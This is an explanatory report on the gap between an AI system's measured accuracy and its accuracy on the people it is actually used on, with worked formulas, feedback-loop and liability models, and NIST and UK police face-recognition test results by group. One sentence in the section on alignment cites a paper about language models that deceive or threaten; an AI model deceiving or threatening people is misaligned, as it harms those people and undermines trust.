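# AI systems used on populations that their evaluations did not represent

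## What it means to test on one population and use on another

Evaluators measure an AI system's accuracy by running it on people or inputs for which the correct answers are known and counting its mistakes. Those people or inputs are the evaluation population. Hospitals, police forces, companies and individuals then use the system on other people and inputs, the deployment population, which may differ from the evaluation population.

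Suppose a system gets 2% of cases from group A wrong and 10% of cases from group B. If the test set is 90% A and 10% B, the tester will report an overall error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. A customer whose cases are 40% A and 60% B will see an error rate of 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%. The error rate more than doubles because the mix of groups is different, even though the system performs on each group exactly as it did in the test.

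The 2% and the 10% are group error rates. Each is the share of cases from one group that the system gets wrong, for a stated kind of error. The customer's 40% and 60% are exposure shares, the fraction of all uses that involve each group. Exposure shares count uses, not people, so a commuter whose face is scanned every morning is counted each time. The 6.8% is the deployment-weighted error, the average of the group error rates weighted by exposure share.

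### The gap between the two averages

The distance between the customer's figure and the tester's has a simple form:

gap = sum over groups of (exposure share − test share) × group error rate

In the example, group A contributes (40% − 90%) × 2%, which is −1 percentage point, and group B contributes (60% − 10%) × 10%, which is +5 points. Together they add up to the 4-point gap between 2.8% and 6.8%. Shares add up to 100%, so whatever one group gains, the others lose. With two groups, the gap therefore equals the shift in share (50 points) times the difference in error rates (8 points).

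The gap is positive when use has shifted, on balance, towards groups on which the system does worse. It is zero if the test and actual use have the same mix of groups, or if every group has the same error rate, however much the mixes differ. It can also be zero because differences between the mixes cancel out. Suppose three groups with error rates of 2%, 6% and 10% are equally represented in the test, but actual use excludes the middle group and splits evenly between the other two. The average error rate is 6% in both cases, so the overall figure does not show that a third of the test set was irrelevant.

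A negative gap means the system does better in use than in its evaluation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives an example of both a positive and a negative gap. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy; another collects 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on randomly chosen German cats and dogs is 90.7%. The first tester's result was too high for that population and the second's too low, though neither made a mistake in running the test. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must appear in proportion to how often they occur in the field.

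The calculation so far assumes that each group's error rate stays the same in deployment, but it may change. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a difference in averages between two populations into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to different outcomes for similar cases. The gap formula measures only the first part. If the customer's cameras are poor and group B's error rate rises from 10% to 12%, the deployment-weighted error becomes 8%, and 1.2 of the 5.2 points of gap come from the higher error rate rather than the mix. Reweighting the old test results would not reveal those 1.2 points.

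A well-built system can still have a high error rate for one group. For example, if every patient in group A has either a 1% or a 99% risk of a disease, and every patient in group B has a 30% risk, the best possible model will still err on 1% of A and 30% of B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when data differ between groups, a model that is optimal for each group will generally not perform equally on them. The errors still matter to the people in group B, but the remedy may be a better measurement or a second opinion, and more training data of the same kind may not help. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if some selection process determined who was in the test data, a group's measured error rate may be wrong for that group in the wider population, and correcting it requires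 explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A system that flags cases can make two kinds of error. It produces a false positive when it flags a case it should not have flagged, and a false negative when it misses one it should have flagged. Such a system usually computes a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which the system reports a match or raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

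Face search illustrates this trade-off. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, and the software compares it with the pictures in a reference database. The software may fail to return the right picture when the person is in the database, or may return somebody else above the threshold when the person is not. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that return somebody above the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured both errors for the software that runs face searches on the UK's Police National Database, using pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 reference images.

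| Threshold | Group | In the database but missed | Absent but matched (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Asian | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | Black | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | White | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | Asian | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | Black | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | White | 1.3% | 0.04% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software works best for Asian subjects. At 0.8 it still misses very few of them, but an Asian person who is not in the database is about a hundred times as likely as a White person to be matched to someone else. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the White figure is as large as the figure itself, but the difference is statistically significant. Which group has "the lowest accuracy" therefore depends on the type of error and the threshold. Results also vary within groups. At 0.8, the 5.5% figure for Black subjects is an average of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

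A face recognition algorithm can do well on one type of error and badly on another for the same group. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US standards institute NIST, trace this to similarity scores. If an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of pictures from one group than to pairs from another, two pictures of the same person in that group clear the threshold more easily, which means fewer misses (false negatives). Pictures of two different people also clear it more easily, which means more false matches. Nearly all biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody, so they don't correct for the difference in scores. Grother and colleagues therefore ask for both error rates, for each group, at the threshold in use. Most of the reporting they had seen covered only false negatives.

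A group's share of exposure also depends on the kind of error. The false positives in the table can only happen in a search for someone who is not in the database, so each group's weight should be its share of those searches. Grother and colleagues mention door-entry systems that impostors almost never try to fool. The false positive rate hardly matters there, however much it differs between groups, because so few uses could produce a false positive. It is also unclear whose exposure to count. In a police search, a false match harms the person whose stored picture came up, and the person in the probe image may never hear of it.

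The National Physical Laboratory also applied the weighted calculation to its own results, at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of probes from each combination of ethnicity and sex, 34% of searches for people not in the database returned a match. Weighted by the census of England and Wales, the figure was 15%, and weighted by arrest numbers, it was 13%. The gap is large and negative because the balanced test contained far more people from the groups with high false positive rates than the other two mixes did. Yet the rate for Black women at that threshold is 71.6% under all three weightings. For this reason, some evaluators prefer to report the worst-group error, the highest error rate among the groups considered, which does not change with the mix.

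### Three claims that often run together

People who object that an AI system "was not tested on the people it is used on" may mean any of three things.

People who say that an evaluation did not represent a population may mean that groups make up different shares of the test than of the population in use. The gap formula gives the effect of this difference, which can be bad, harmless or even favourable.

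They may mean that the testers included so few people from some group that nobody knows how well the system works for it. If the test set in the opening example held 300 cases, then 30 came from group B, and its 10% error rate means 3 mistakes. The exact 95% interval for 3 errors in 30 cases, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 2% to 27%. At the low end, group B fares no worse than group A, while at the high end the customer's error rate is 17% instead of 6.8%. Even zero mistakes in 30 cases would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%. With 300 errors in 3,000 cases, the interval narrows to between about 9% and 11%.

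A small example is *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about the hospital records of 43 patients from one medical centre in Boston. Of these patients, 76.7% are White, which leaves about ten others. The paper reports accuracy by demographic group but calls the comparisons "severely underpowered" and advises against drawing conclusions from them.

Even a representative test set can leave the error rate for a small group very uncertain. If 10% of actual uses fell on group B, a test set of 300 with 30 cases from B would satisfy Wiesbrock's rule of proportion exactly, but 30 cases are too few to estimate B's error rate well. A tester can include more cases from B than its share of use would supply, and still estimate the overall average correctly by weighting the results by each group's share of actual use.

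The remaining claim, and the most serious, is that use is heaviest where measured accuracy is lowest. This can be true even when the test has the same mix of groups as actual use. If group B makes up 60% of both, the tester correctly reports an error rate of 6.8%, but most uses still involve the group with five times the error rate. Conversely, if B makes up 1% of the test and 20% of use, the test understates the error rate (2.1% against 3.6%), but four in five uses involve the group that the system handles well. Critics often make this claim alongside the complaint about untested groups, but the two are hard to reconcile, because nobody can say that measured accuracy is lowest for a group unless someone has tested that group on more than 30 cases.

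"Heaviest" is also ambiguous, because a group can have a small share of total exposure but high exposure per person. In the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory used, for example, Black people account for about a tenth of arrests among the three ethnic groups counted but are 4% of the population. The deployment-weighted error reflects a group's share of exposure but not its exposure per person, which a member of the group would reasonably care about.

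How often people use an AI system for a task can be systematically related to how often it makes errors on that task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economist's model of uneven AI performance, Gans (2026) describes a bridge made of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are the weak ones. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In the same model, a walker who can see which spans are weak avoids them, so use concentrates where the system performs well. Several mechanisms could shift real use toward a system's weak or strong areas, and data are needed to determine which mechanisms dominate in a given domain.

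### Evaluation bias and deployment bias

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from two computer scientists at MIT. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) divided the sources of harm into six and distinguished the "development population", on which builders train and test a model, from the "use population", on which people later use it. The later version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), added a seventh source, learning bias, which covers modelling choices that widen differences in performance.

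Under a 2021 definition, evaluation bias occurs when the benchmark data for a task do not represent the population the system is used on. The standard example is commercial face analysis, which performed far worse on dark-skinned women. They made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. An error rate 30 points higher on 4.4% of the images raises the average by only 1.3 points, so a developer watching the average had little reason to look further. Representation bias occurs when the training data contain too few examples of a group, so the model performs badly on it. The two biases compound each other because a group that is underrepresented in the training data is often underrepresented in the benchmark too, which hides its higher error rate.

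The 2019 text described evaluation bias slightly differently, as a failure to "equally represent" the parts of the use population, and suggested averages that weight groups equally. This is a different goal from weighting groups by their share of the use population. In the opening example, equal weights give 6%, which differs from both the tester's figure and the customer's.

Suresh and Guttag use "deployment bias" for a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people actually use it, as when a court uses a score meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. Despite its name, this is a different problem from the one this report covers, because the fault lies in the purpose the score is used for and would remain even if the defendants matched the test population exactly.

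None of the seven terms covers the possibility that a system is used most where its measured accuracy is lowest. Establishing that requires both error rates for each group and records of the people and inputs on which operators actually run the system. The error rates must come from enough cases and measure a specified kind of error at the threshold in use. The National Physical Laboratory had the error rates but had to use a census and a table of arrests in place of the records, so it called its profile of searches hypothetical.

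## Why use may concentrate where accuracy is lowest

The gap formula works for any mix of groups, so it gives no reason to expect heavy use where error rates are high. A reason has to come from how people decide where to use a system, who bears the consequences of its mistakes and what happens after a mistake. Some of the mechanisms below increase use on a group and others leave a group with a higher error rate, and the pattern appears only when both kinds affect the same group at once.

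### The buyer is not the person judged

Someone whose phone keeps failing to recognise their face can type a code instead, but a defendant whom a court scores for risk of reoffending cannot move the case to a court with a better model. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes the people who build, buy or run an AI system from the people it affects, and argues that the most consequential failures arise when these are different people. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. Shoppers whose faces the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid scanned were in much the same position.

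The mechanism assumes that errors do little harm to the operator and that the person judged can't easily avoid the system. Even if both assumptions hold, they only remove a reason to use the system less on a badly served group. They don't explain why it is used on that group in the first place. Child-welfare hotlines show how this could happen. In some places a call worker uses a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report of neglect. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported again, whatever the true risk to the child. The score is used again with every report. If it is also less accurate for those families, it is used more often on the people it judges less accurately, without their having chosen it.

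The best evidence for this mechanism would come from a product that is voluntary in some places and compulsory in others. After a run of errors, the affected group should make up a smaller share of the people the product is used on where it is voluntary, and about the same share where it is compulsory. It would be evidence against the mechanism if an operator withdrew a system from the sites with the most false alarms because staff time or lawsuits made those alarms expensive.

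### Experts and data are scarce in the same places

Suppose the specialists at a city hospital misread 4% of scans, and an AI tool misreads 2% of the same scans. At a rural clinic with no specialist, staff misread 30% of scans, and the tool, whose training data included few rural patients, misreads 10%. Adopting the tool would lower the error rate by 2 percentage points at the hospital and by 20 at the clinic. The clinic therefore has far more reason to adopt it, even though the tool is five times as likely to be wrong there.

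A shortage of experts can also make the tool less accurate in the clinic, because training and testing a diagnostic model usually takes scans that experts have labelled. The argument therefore assumes that low accuracy and high demand have a common cause, and that buyers compare the tool with what they have now. If so, heavy use where accuracy is lowest may be good for the patients concerned. Judging that requires comparing the tool's 10% error rate with the 30% error rate of what the clinic has now.

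Lack of money could limit AI use where accuracy is lowest, because places without specialists often also lack scanners, software budgets and reliable connections. The American imaging company RadNet charges patients $40 for an optional AI reading of a mammogram, and a charge like that steers use towards people who can pay. To find out whether a shortage of specialists affects use more than a lack of money does, researchers would need to compare uses per patient and error rates for one product across many sites with the number of specialists at each.

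Data can also be scarce because an institution has been turning people away. A lender learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan, so its test set consists of approved applicants, but its model scores everyone who applies. A group that the lender mostly refuses will therefore make up a larger share of the people scored than of the test set. Coston and colleagues report that in consumer lending data, differences in predictions between groups were notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. They also cite an analysis of New York police stops in which disparities in error rates persisted across all residents even when there were none among the people stopped.

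### Past use attracts more use

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, and police forces use the forecasts to plan patrols. Officers record the crimes they find on patrol, and those records feed the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas covered by a single officer. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate. The first version of the model also assumes that an area without an officer produces no records.

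Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4% of their time in the 11% area. In the urn model, that area's small advantage compounds, and in the long run the officer goes only there. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and the records never show that the areas are alike.

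Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports can greatly weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. When both kinds of record count equally, under their formula the officer goes to the 11% area on 53.6% of days, barely more than the proportional figure. This result assumes that residents' reports follow the true crime rate, but they acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is noisy and skewed by area.

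The same researchers ran the urn model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Patrols allocated in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area. When the data included only crimes that officers discovered themselves, the model sent all of them there. Simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct split. The researchers proposed discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. For example, if 90% of patrols go to one area, the force drops 90% of the crimes they find there from the training data. With this change, the simulated patrols settled around the correct split.

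The urn model explains why use concentrates in one area, but it does not include group error rates. For use to concentrate where accuracy is lowest, the errors themselves have to feed the loop. Suppose a system logs its alerts and nobody checks them, so a false alert adds a ball just as a real crime does. Two areas have the same 10% crime rate, but false alerts raise one area's logged rate to 11%. As in the earlier case, the officer ends up permanently in the area with more false alerts. Missed crimes have the opposite effect, because an area where the system overlooks crime adds fewer balls and loses visits. Ensign and colleagues do not model either kind of error. If this mechanism were operating, searches would increase after false matches, and the increase would disappear when staff verified matches before recording them.

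### Accuracy for a small or costly group earns less

A developer who earns a fee per use has less reason to improve accuracy for a group that is small or expensive to serve. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, work this out for a firm whose tool recommends one of two treatments. The firm chooses an accuracy for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of patients. Its costs rise with the square of the distance from 50% accuracy, and they rise faster for the disadvantaged group because data on that group are sparse. The physician knows the tool's accuracy for each group and decides when to use it. Patients have no say. Without any legal liability, the firm's most profitable choices are:

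accuracy for the advantaged group = 1/2 + fee / cost

accuracy for the disadvantaged group = 1/2 + relative size × fee / higher cost

Here "cost" means the coefficient that sets how quickly expense grows with accuracy. If the fee is 0.4 times the advantaged group's coefficient, the tool is right for 90% of that group. If the disadvantaged group is 80% as large as the advantaged group and its coefficient is 1.6 times as high, the tool is right for 70% of it at the same fee.

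In this model, a physician who knows the tool's accuracy for each group uses it less often for the group where it is less accurate. She consults it only when she is unsure enough for its answer to change her decision, and a less accurate tool can do that in fewer cases. If she weighs the net cost of using it at 5% of the benefit of the right treatment, she will use it for 70% of advantaged patients and 30% of disadvantaged ones. The disadvantaged group makes up 44% of patients but would account for only 26% of uses. A physician who knew only the overall accuracy would have no reason to treat the groups differently, so the disadvantaged group would account for 44% of uses.

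Luan and colleagues mainly study a US rule that makes healthcare providers liable for discriminatory use of clinical algorithms. They model this liability as a cost to the physician when she follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient and the tool is less accurate for that group. If the tool stays the same, she uses it less for those patients. The firm then loses fees and may invest in making the tool more accurate for them, so as liability rises, use of the tool for these patients can first fall and then recover. Above some level of liability, the firm switches to equal accuracy for both groups. In the example above, accuracy would then be about 78% for everyone, which is 8 points higher for the disadvantaged group and 12 points lower for the other.

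Directly requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off when liability is low and the fee is in a middle range. Advantaged patients lose accuracy. For disadvantaged patients, the better tool leads the physician to use it in more cases where the medical gain is smaller than the patient's cost, and her payment for each use makes this more likely. So the model supports the claim that costly groups get worse tools, but it conflicts with the claim that these groups are more exposed to such tools. Data on developers' spending by group could test the first claim. Comparing physicians' use by group before and after the liability rule took effect could test the second.

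### Badly served users leave

When people can stop using a system, its errors reduce their exposure to it by driving some of them away. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on minority accents, which discourages speakers with those accents from using it. In the paper's model, a group's users in the next period are the current users who stay plus new arrivals. The fraction who stay falls as the group's error rate rises, and in one version it equals one minus the error rate.

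Suppose a system has error rates of 2% for group A and 10% for group B, and starts with 1,000 users from each. In every period, 2% of A's users and 10% of B's leave, ignoring new arrivals for now. After ten periods, A has 817 users (1,000 × 0.98¹⁰) and B has 349 (1,000 × 0.90¹⁰). Group B's share of users has fallen from 50% to 30%, which lowers the average error from 6.0% to 4.4% (0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10%).

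An operator who measures average error among current users will see it drop by more than a quarter, even though the system has not improved for anyone. New users keep group B from disappearing but do not undo the effect. If equal numbers from each group join every period, B eventually settles at 17% of users and average error at 3.3%.

Retraining can make matters worse because a group that has mostly left contributes little to the next round of training data. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that was initially about equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the retrained classifier favoured the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision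 Making*. If groups that make up a larger share of users are treated better and therefore retained better, then under mild starting conditions a group whose share begins to shrink will keep shrinking. Common fairness rules may not prevent this. For instance, equal false positive rates won't retain loan applicants if people leave because they are rejected.

The evidence from real people is weaker than the mathematical argument. Hashimoto and colleagues hired 1,000 people online to copy tweets in African-American or standard American English using an autocomplete system. Participants said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used their answers to simulate user numbers. A training method that gives more weight to badly served cases raised stated retention for African-American English from 0.70 to 0.85. But participants were assigned a dialect, and the researchers did not observe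 anyone leaving a product they relied on. Participants' comments also suggested that they cared more about correct slang than correct common words, so a developer's error rate may be a poor predictor of who leaves.

### Where the pattern should appear

The same two error rates can produce very different exposure, depending on what happens after an error. The table starts with equal shares and leaves out new arrivals. In the last row, each error causes one extra use in the next period, for example when a false match puts someone on a list for further checks.

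| What follows an error | Group B's share of uses after ten periods | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The person leaves | 30% | 4.4% |
| The person cannot leave | 50% | 6.0% |
| The person cannot leave, and the error causes another use | 68% | 7.4% |

If these mechanisms are right, compulsory systems should be used most on the people for whom they are least accurate, particularly when errors lead to more searches or checks. The pattern should be milder where good alternatives are scarce. People could leave, but only for something worse, so many will put up with a 10% error rate. Where users have good alternatives, the pattern should weaken further and may reverse.

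Choice only helps if people can see the errors. The walker on Gans's bridge and the physician in the liability model both know where the weak spots are. Somebody who uses a chatbot to translate into a language they can't read doesn't, and may keep using a bad translator for years. If voluntary use is measured long after launch, there may be few users from the badly served group only because the rest have already left. Testing whether people leave therefore requires following those who joined at the start.

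### Whether to call it an alignment failure

No published source appears to use the phrase "structural alignment failure" for heavy use of AI systems where they are least accurate. The closest wording is in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026), but that paper is about language models that deceive or threaten because they have absorbed patterns of human conflict and bargaining from text.

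The case for calling this risk structural draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which argues against sorting all AI risks into accidents and misuse, because incentives can cause harm that no one intends. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour may leave the risk largely unchanged. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had disabled the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. Similarly, a developer might test on convenient data, a buyer might rely on average accuracy, and an agency might use the tool where it is short of staff, without any of them wanting the tool to be used most where it is least accurate.

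LaCroix's account of misalignment includes any case in which a proxy departs from its purpose or people lack the information to judge a system, and he counts test data and benchmarks as proxies for real-world distributions. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat a deployed system's behaviour as a product of the model, the software around it and the context of use, which includes the user population. A test of the model alone therefore can't establish how aligned the deployed system is.

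This belongs to a wider literature on "sociotechnical alignment", which covers institutions as well as models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together. A survey of the field, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), observes that researchers often adopt safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether criteria developed for one population suit another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), though sympathetic to the approach, warns that the term could become too broad to give developers and policymakers much guidance.

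Others would say that the field already has words for this. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. By that definition, a face matcher with a 10% error rate for one group is inaccurate but not necessarily misaligned. Coston and colleagues use the term "population misalignment" for data that don't represent the target population, but they class it as a threat to external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it. They treat value alignment as a separate question that is hard to assess until validity is established. Hashimoto and colleagues describe their problem as one of fairness.

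Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criterion is more useful here than the label, and it gives different results for different mechanisms. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, a single police force could break the feedback loop by filtering its own data, so that problem is not very structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list accidental algorithmic bias among the risks that single companies or countries can suitably address. The liability model fits their idea better, since a penalty on physicians changes what the firm builds and can reduce the protected group's access to the tool. It is fair to call causes like that one "structural", but "alignment" adds little when a classifier performs the task its operator set, only less accurately for some people than for others.

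## Face recognition tested on assembled image sets

Face recognition software does one of two jobs. In one-to-one verification, it compares two pictures to determine whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. One-to-many search is the face search described earlier, although some operators set no threshold and take the closest matches. In both, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how similar two lists are.

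A database search gives the software many more chances to make a false match than a single comparison does. Suppose pictures of two different people have a one in a million chance of scoring above the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who isn't in the database has a 0.1% chance of returning at least one false match from 1,000 images, and a 16% chance from 180,000. For a group whose chance per comparison is ten in a million, the figures are 1% and 83%. The gap between the groups is tenfold in the small database but only fivefold in the large one, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some search algorithms don't work as a simple series of one-to-one comparisons, however, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page says that testers must measure those separately.

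*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face software, tested how well three commercial programs guess whether a face is male or female, not how well they recognize whose face it is. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the programs on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type and sex. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

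Guessing a person's sex from one picture differs from matching two pictures. A classifier learns its categories in training, whereas a recognition system usually compares people who were not in its training data. Grother and colleagues object that critics have widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies did not evaluate. They ran tests at NIST partly to find out whether recognition had a similar problem.

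### NIST's tests of many algorithms

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

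False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged people. Several algorithms from Chinese developers instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matter, although NIST did not retrain any algorithm or try to establish causes.

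The group with the most false negatives differed between mugshots and border-crossing pictures. In mugshots, Black people had the fewest false negatives, and Asian and American Indian people had more. In border-crossing pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since police take mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races, while border officers have to work quickly. They add that the mugshot result may reflect the number of years between each person's two pictures rather than race.

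How testers pair people also changes the result. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which false positives were about a hundred times as common between people of the same age, sex and race as between people paired at random. A test that uses random pairs will therefore greatly understate the false positive rate among people who resemble each other.

Some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. They came from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. Their false positive rates stayed about the same as the database grew, so the multiplication above does not apply to them. One of the NEC algorithms was, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had evaluated. NIST did not average its results across algorithms because an operator normally uses only one.

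Large gaps persist in newer results. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a search test with 858,098 probe images and a reference database of 727,975 border-crossing pictures. NIST sorts the people pictured into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth. It compares several false positive identification rates with the rate for Eastern European women. Its examples range from at most 3 times that rate to about 19 times for West African women and about 200 times for East Asian women.

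Those ratios depend on how well an algorithm tells members of a group apart and on how many of them are in the database. NIST's contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are with someone of the same sex and region, and the chance of one is proportional to the number of such people, adjusting for group size would lower the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raise the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. NIST warns that the rates do not generalise to other databases.

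### The Police National Database test

The National Physical Laboratory removed this imbalance in its test of the Police National Database's search software, made by Cognitec. The reference images were custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, plus police cadets under 18. There were 98 Asian volunteers, 111 Black, 168 White and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. Staff took custody-style pictures of them, as well as pictures with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers also took selfies.

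The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns somebody in every search for a person who is not in the database. The laboratory therefore measured both types of error at five thresholds.

| Threshold | In the database and found | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, Black men | FPIR, White women | FPIR, White men |
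|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets the software find about 7 more of every 100 people who are in the database, but the additional false matches fall almost entirely on some groups. At 0.8, when the person searched for is not in the database, the software returns somebody else in one in ten searches for Black women and in almost none for White people. The false match rate also differs by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

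These percentages come from thousands of searches but only a few hundred people. A volunteer whose face resembles a stored one may produce false matches in many pictures, so the number of people limits the precision. The 9.9% figure comes from 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. At 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences too small to test for statistical significance.

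A threshold also affects whose stored pictures come up by mistake. The laboratory calculated this for probes spread evenly over the six combinations of ethnicity and sex. Without a threshold, Black women made up 20% of the people wrongly ranked first and White men 13%. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 37% and 4%. The threshold reduced false matches for every group, but the remaining ones were distributed much more unequally.

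### The same volunteers, different software

The laboratory used the same pictures to test an Idemia algorithm, which is intended for a new national face-matching service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest score for pictures of two different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores produced no false matches or missed matches for any group.

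The laboratory found the error-free range using the same pictures on which it reports no errors, so new pictures could narrow or eliminate that range. The test also included only 60 Black women. Even if none of them had a false match, the true share of Black women who would have one could be as high as about 6%, using the same kind of exact interval that gives an upper limit of 12% for no errors in 30 cases.

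Each developer uses its own scale of scores, so comparing the algorithms where both make mistakes requires thresholds with similar overall error rates. The table compares them at thresholds with similar overall false positive rates. It also includes software from a third company, Corsight, which the laboratory tested on street video.

| Software and threshold | FPIR, everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
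|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Corsight (video), 40 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 15.6% |

At an overall rate of 2% to 3%, the rate for Black subjects is more than a hundred times the White rate with Cognitec's software and 1.6 times with Idemia's. Cognitec's version dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory* page. Both tests used essentially the same volunteers, photographs and custody pictures, so most of the difference between the two results must come from the software. Differences in how the groups' faces look therefore don't make a large gap unavoidable, and a police force may remove most of the gap by replacing its software.

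At a threshold where it missed 5% of people overall, Idemia's algorithm found 97.4% of Asian subjects, 95.2% of White subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. Cognitec's software, at a threshold of 0.9, also found Asian subjects most often and Black subjects least often.

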